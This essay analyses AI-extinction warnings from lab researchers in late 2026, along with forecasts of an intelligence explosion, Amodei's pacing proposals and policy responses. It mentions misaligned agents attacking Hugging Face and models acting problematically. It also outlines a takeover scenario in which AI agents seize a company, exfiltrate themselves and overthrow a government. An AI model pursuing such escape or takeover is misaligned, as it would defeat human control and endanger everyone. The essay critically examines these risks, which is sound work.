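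### Pachocki, Coxon and their colleagues

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind" on 6 September, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On the same day, OpenAI said it had achieved one of its goals by building an "automated research intern". Pachocki's warning was about control, the second of the three factors, but he didn't give a probability or a date by which companies should slow down.

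Two days later Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, summarises his complaint that Anthropic considered itself the only responsible company and was therefore racing to reach superintelligence first. Coxon told CNN that he was less afraid of what the models could already do than of people using AI to make AI more intelligent.

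Coxon also wrote that the people building AI, including his former colleagues, believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers used milder words with the press than in private. If he is right, historians who rely on published statements will date the alarm too late. But "could" covers a 1% chance as well as a 50% one, so even if his account is accurate, it doesn't show how large his colleagues thought the risk was.

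Several people at the companies publicly agreed with him within two days. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, said such fears were common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to put on extinction, but thought humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that preventing such a disaster had been his job.

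Most of these posts are better evidence of candour than of a change of mind. People whose job is to prevent a disaster presumably thought it possible before September. They may have spoken then because Coxon had gone first. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement hoped its signatures would similarly make it easier for others to speak.

Paul Christiano did describe a change in his view. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The timing was new, since he had worked on this danger for at least a decade and had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016.

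### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei joined them on 12 September with a new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which Puel (2026) introduced to French readers the same day in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that within 6 to 12 months a stronger group of agents might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage if it was as badly aligned as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

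He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
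3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify them.

The first step makes the others possible. If two companies promise to spend an extra three months testing each new model, each will suspect the other of cheating unless a neutral party can check. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

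Amodei had changed his mind about what to do. In January he had wanted limited rules until the evidence became stronger, and by September he thought it had. He may have applied the same standard both times, and he did not say whether his probability of disaster had risen. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of that time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

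That is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker one about rules. Nobody needed a powerful model to start writing the shared safety rules proposed in the 2023 pause letter. Three years later, more than a thousand employees complained that the tools for slowing down did not exist.

### The paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September, Hinton and Pachocki published a paper on automated AI research with others including a co-founder of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Their main argument, according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, is that once AI matches expert researchers, one developer could run enough copies to equal millions of the best human researchers. A year's worth of progress might then take only weeks, leaving governments little time to react.

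This is close to Good's argument of 1965, but the new paper deals with the premise he left out. It calls an intelligence explosion far from certain and lists what could prevent one, including a shortage of computing power, parts of the work that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. Suppose a year of progress requires four training runs, each taking three months and depending on the results of the last. A million extra researchers could finish that sequence in a few weeks only if they found a way to shorten the runs or to learn the same things from smaller ones.

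The authors ask governments to require incident reports, independent evaluators and safety rules for testing powerful systems, and to prepare ways to pause some AI research. These measures could be worthwhile even to someone who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10%, because they would have to be in place before it began. Incident reports would be useful even without one. Axios had just revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models acted in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic, although most had caused no known harm.

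### Forecasts in November

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI writer Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. What the leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd had also expected slower progress.

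The forecasts moved again after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had made their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Until then, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave AI that can do all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

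METR's report had surprised them badly. They took it to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that speed less than a 4% chance. For one of their new forecasts, they kept that model and used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This method is risky, because when nearly all of a model's simulations turn out wrong, the few that fit may do so for the wrong reasons. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the model alone. However, most of the methods rely on data from one company.

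On 13 November Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind too. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

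Others who followed the same news were more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought anyone surprised by METR's report should have believed what the companies had been saying for months. But forecasters had good reason to wait for METR, because outsiders could not check the companies' statements and the companies stood to gain from sounding impressive.

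The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
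| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things, and AI might outdo the best researchers years before it automates everything else. Even Erdil's one-in-five chance within about two years would be reason enough for a government to prepare. All of these forecasts are about when such AI will arrive, so someone could accept the earliest of them and still agree with LeCun that people will keep control.

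### Why the probabilities cannot be averaged

Christiano gave more precise figures in November, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI, whose board he had joined. Patel (2026) reports the first figure in *Paul Christiano*, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports the second in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Person | Probability | Event | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
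| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None given |
| Hinton (September) | 10% | AI causes human extinction | None reported | None reported |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 | AI exists that is powerful enough to overthrow the government | One year | Nobody slows down |
| Christiano | 50% | Things end disastrously | None reported | Companies go as fast as they can |

The average of these figures, about 26%, is not the probability of any particular outcome. Christiano's first figure is for AI that *could* overthrow a government, so it is mostly a forecast of whether such AI will arrive. His second is for a bad outcome, which doesn't necessarily mean that everyone dies. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is only a lower bound, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 90%.

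The biggest difficulty is that Christiano's 50% applies only if the companies go at full speed. The overall risk also depends on how likely that is and on the risk if they slow down. If slowing down cuts the risk to 10%, an 80% chance of full speed gives an overall risk of 42%, and a 20% chance gives 18%. Two people could agree with everything Christiano said about AI and still differ this much because they disagree about politics. In his November essay, Amodei similarly objected to treating AI risk as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability, because the danger depends on what companies and governments do.

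The sample is also badly skewed. People who shared Coxon's fears replied to his post, but an engineer who put the risk at 0.1% had little reason to. The surveys are still a better guide to the views of the whole field. In the November survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its staff issued these warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was also winning the race it wanted to slow down and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He objected to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, which did not reassure people who suspected that it served the companies' interests.

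A slowdown that applies to everyone can help the leader. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If every company works at half speed, the rival needs twelve months to reach the leader's current position, and the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Someone could therefore propose a slowdown out of sincere concern for safety or just to protect a commercial lead.

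The charge is less convincing when applied to the staff. Coxon gave up his job. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of survival, and insisted that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Promises like that are easy to make. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is better evidence against the charge, because it seems unlikely to attract investors. Warnings can also lead to regulation and lawsuits, which lower the value of a company's shares.

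Lobbying is better evidence of insincerity than the timing of a share sale. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, pointed out that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. This is a serious criticism of OpenAI as a company, but it is weak evidence about whether Pachocki believes what he wrote. If the companies do exaggerate, it makes sense to look at evidence from outside them. Christiano and METR's evaluators know the companies well, but Hinton no longer works for one.

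### Companies that warn and keep building

On 18 November a group of public figures condemned Anthropic for racing towards recursive self-improvement. They called its pursuit of technological dominance "reckless" and wanted to curb its political influence. The Future of Life Institute lists among the signers the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, the founders Igor Babuschkin of xAI and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, several Nobel laureates and the institute's own Max Tegmark. Tegmark accused Anthropic's executives of being two-faced because they warn the public about extinction but tell investors that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage. The institute traces this pattern to 2023, when a leaked presentation offered investors an "algorithm for AI self-teaching".

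Amodei (2026) answered this kind of criticism on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that others will build AI anyway, so a careful company at the front can make the whole industry safer. For example, rivals often became interested in a safety practice after new Anthropic employees told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the race.

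His argument could be right, but nobody has measured both effects. METR has some evidence of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, but there is no comparable figure for how much safer Anthropic has made its competitors. Any company could also make the same argument. If each of four companies considers itself the most careful, all four will conclude that they should lead, which is roughly what Coxon accused Anthropic of doing.

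Someone can sincerely fear a technology and still think it worth building. In Jones's growth model, with a utility curvature of 2, a 10% risk of extinction is far too high if AI brings only wealth, but acceptable if it also doubles people's lifespans. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He could therefore accept a risk like the one Hubinger describes without hypocrisy, but the people who would share that risk have not agreed to it.

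After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models and locked away the unreleased system involved. Some outside experts thought the attack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company had promised to stop development until it had better controls. By the end of July, OpenAI had not said whether it agreed.

### Whether China would stop

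On the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". BCS had made a similar argument against the pause letter in 2023.

Bessent's reply is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone, but hardly any of the year's prominent warnings proposed one. "Pacing the Frontier" called for an international effort, and Amodei wanted to keep restrictions on exports to China during negotiations. Bessent also assumed that the leading country would control the superintelligence it built, but building it first doesn't help if neither government can control it.

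Christiano used the worry about China to argue for slowing down. He thinks the companies' security is so poor that China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving itself. The United States would then lose its lead, and American companies could not stop without falling behind, even if they saw their models going wrong. He wants them to pause work on better training methods until they can protect their models and research secrets. This answers Bessent on his own terms if security can improve faster than Chinese companies catch up by themselves. Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, so he would want more time even if China were not a competitor.

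In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) summarises the disaster Christiano has in mind. AI agents inside a company gain control of it and copy themselves out, then take over computers across the internet and overthrow the government. Häggström had already begun to shorten his forecast for some very large changes from years to months, and Christiano's interview with Patel gave him another reason to do so. But every step of the takeover has to succeed, and people would have some chance to interrupt each one. If there were four steps, each with an independent 70% chance of success, the whole sequence would work only 24% of the time. Superintelligent agents might do much better, or find another route after a failure.

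### What policy followed

The US government had begun to restrict the most capable models before the staff published their July statement. Over the previous two months, it had caused Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. The warnings did not cause those decisions, which Nolan says were made with few rules and little transparency.

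In September the White House took steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China could report AI incidents to each other. It also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, by Amodei's account, recommended industry-wide measures similar to his embedded evaluators. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but it does not slow AI development. The hotline also weakens the claim that China will not cooperate on AI safety at all.

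Anthropic began working with evaluators inside the company. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace development in general. He still considered a complete pause unworkable and undesirable, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would convince the company. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

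Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company would stop releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

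The delay is the clearest case in 2026 of a company giving up time on its main product because of risks it had described. But the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect was probably this small partly because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the six weeks and its competitors had made no matching promise.
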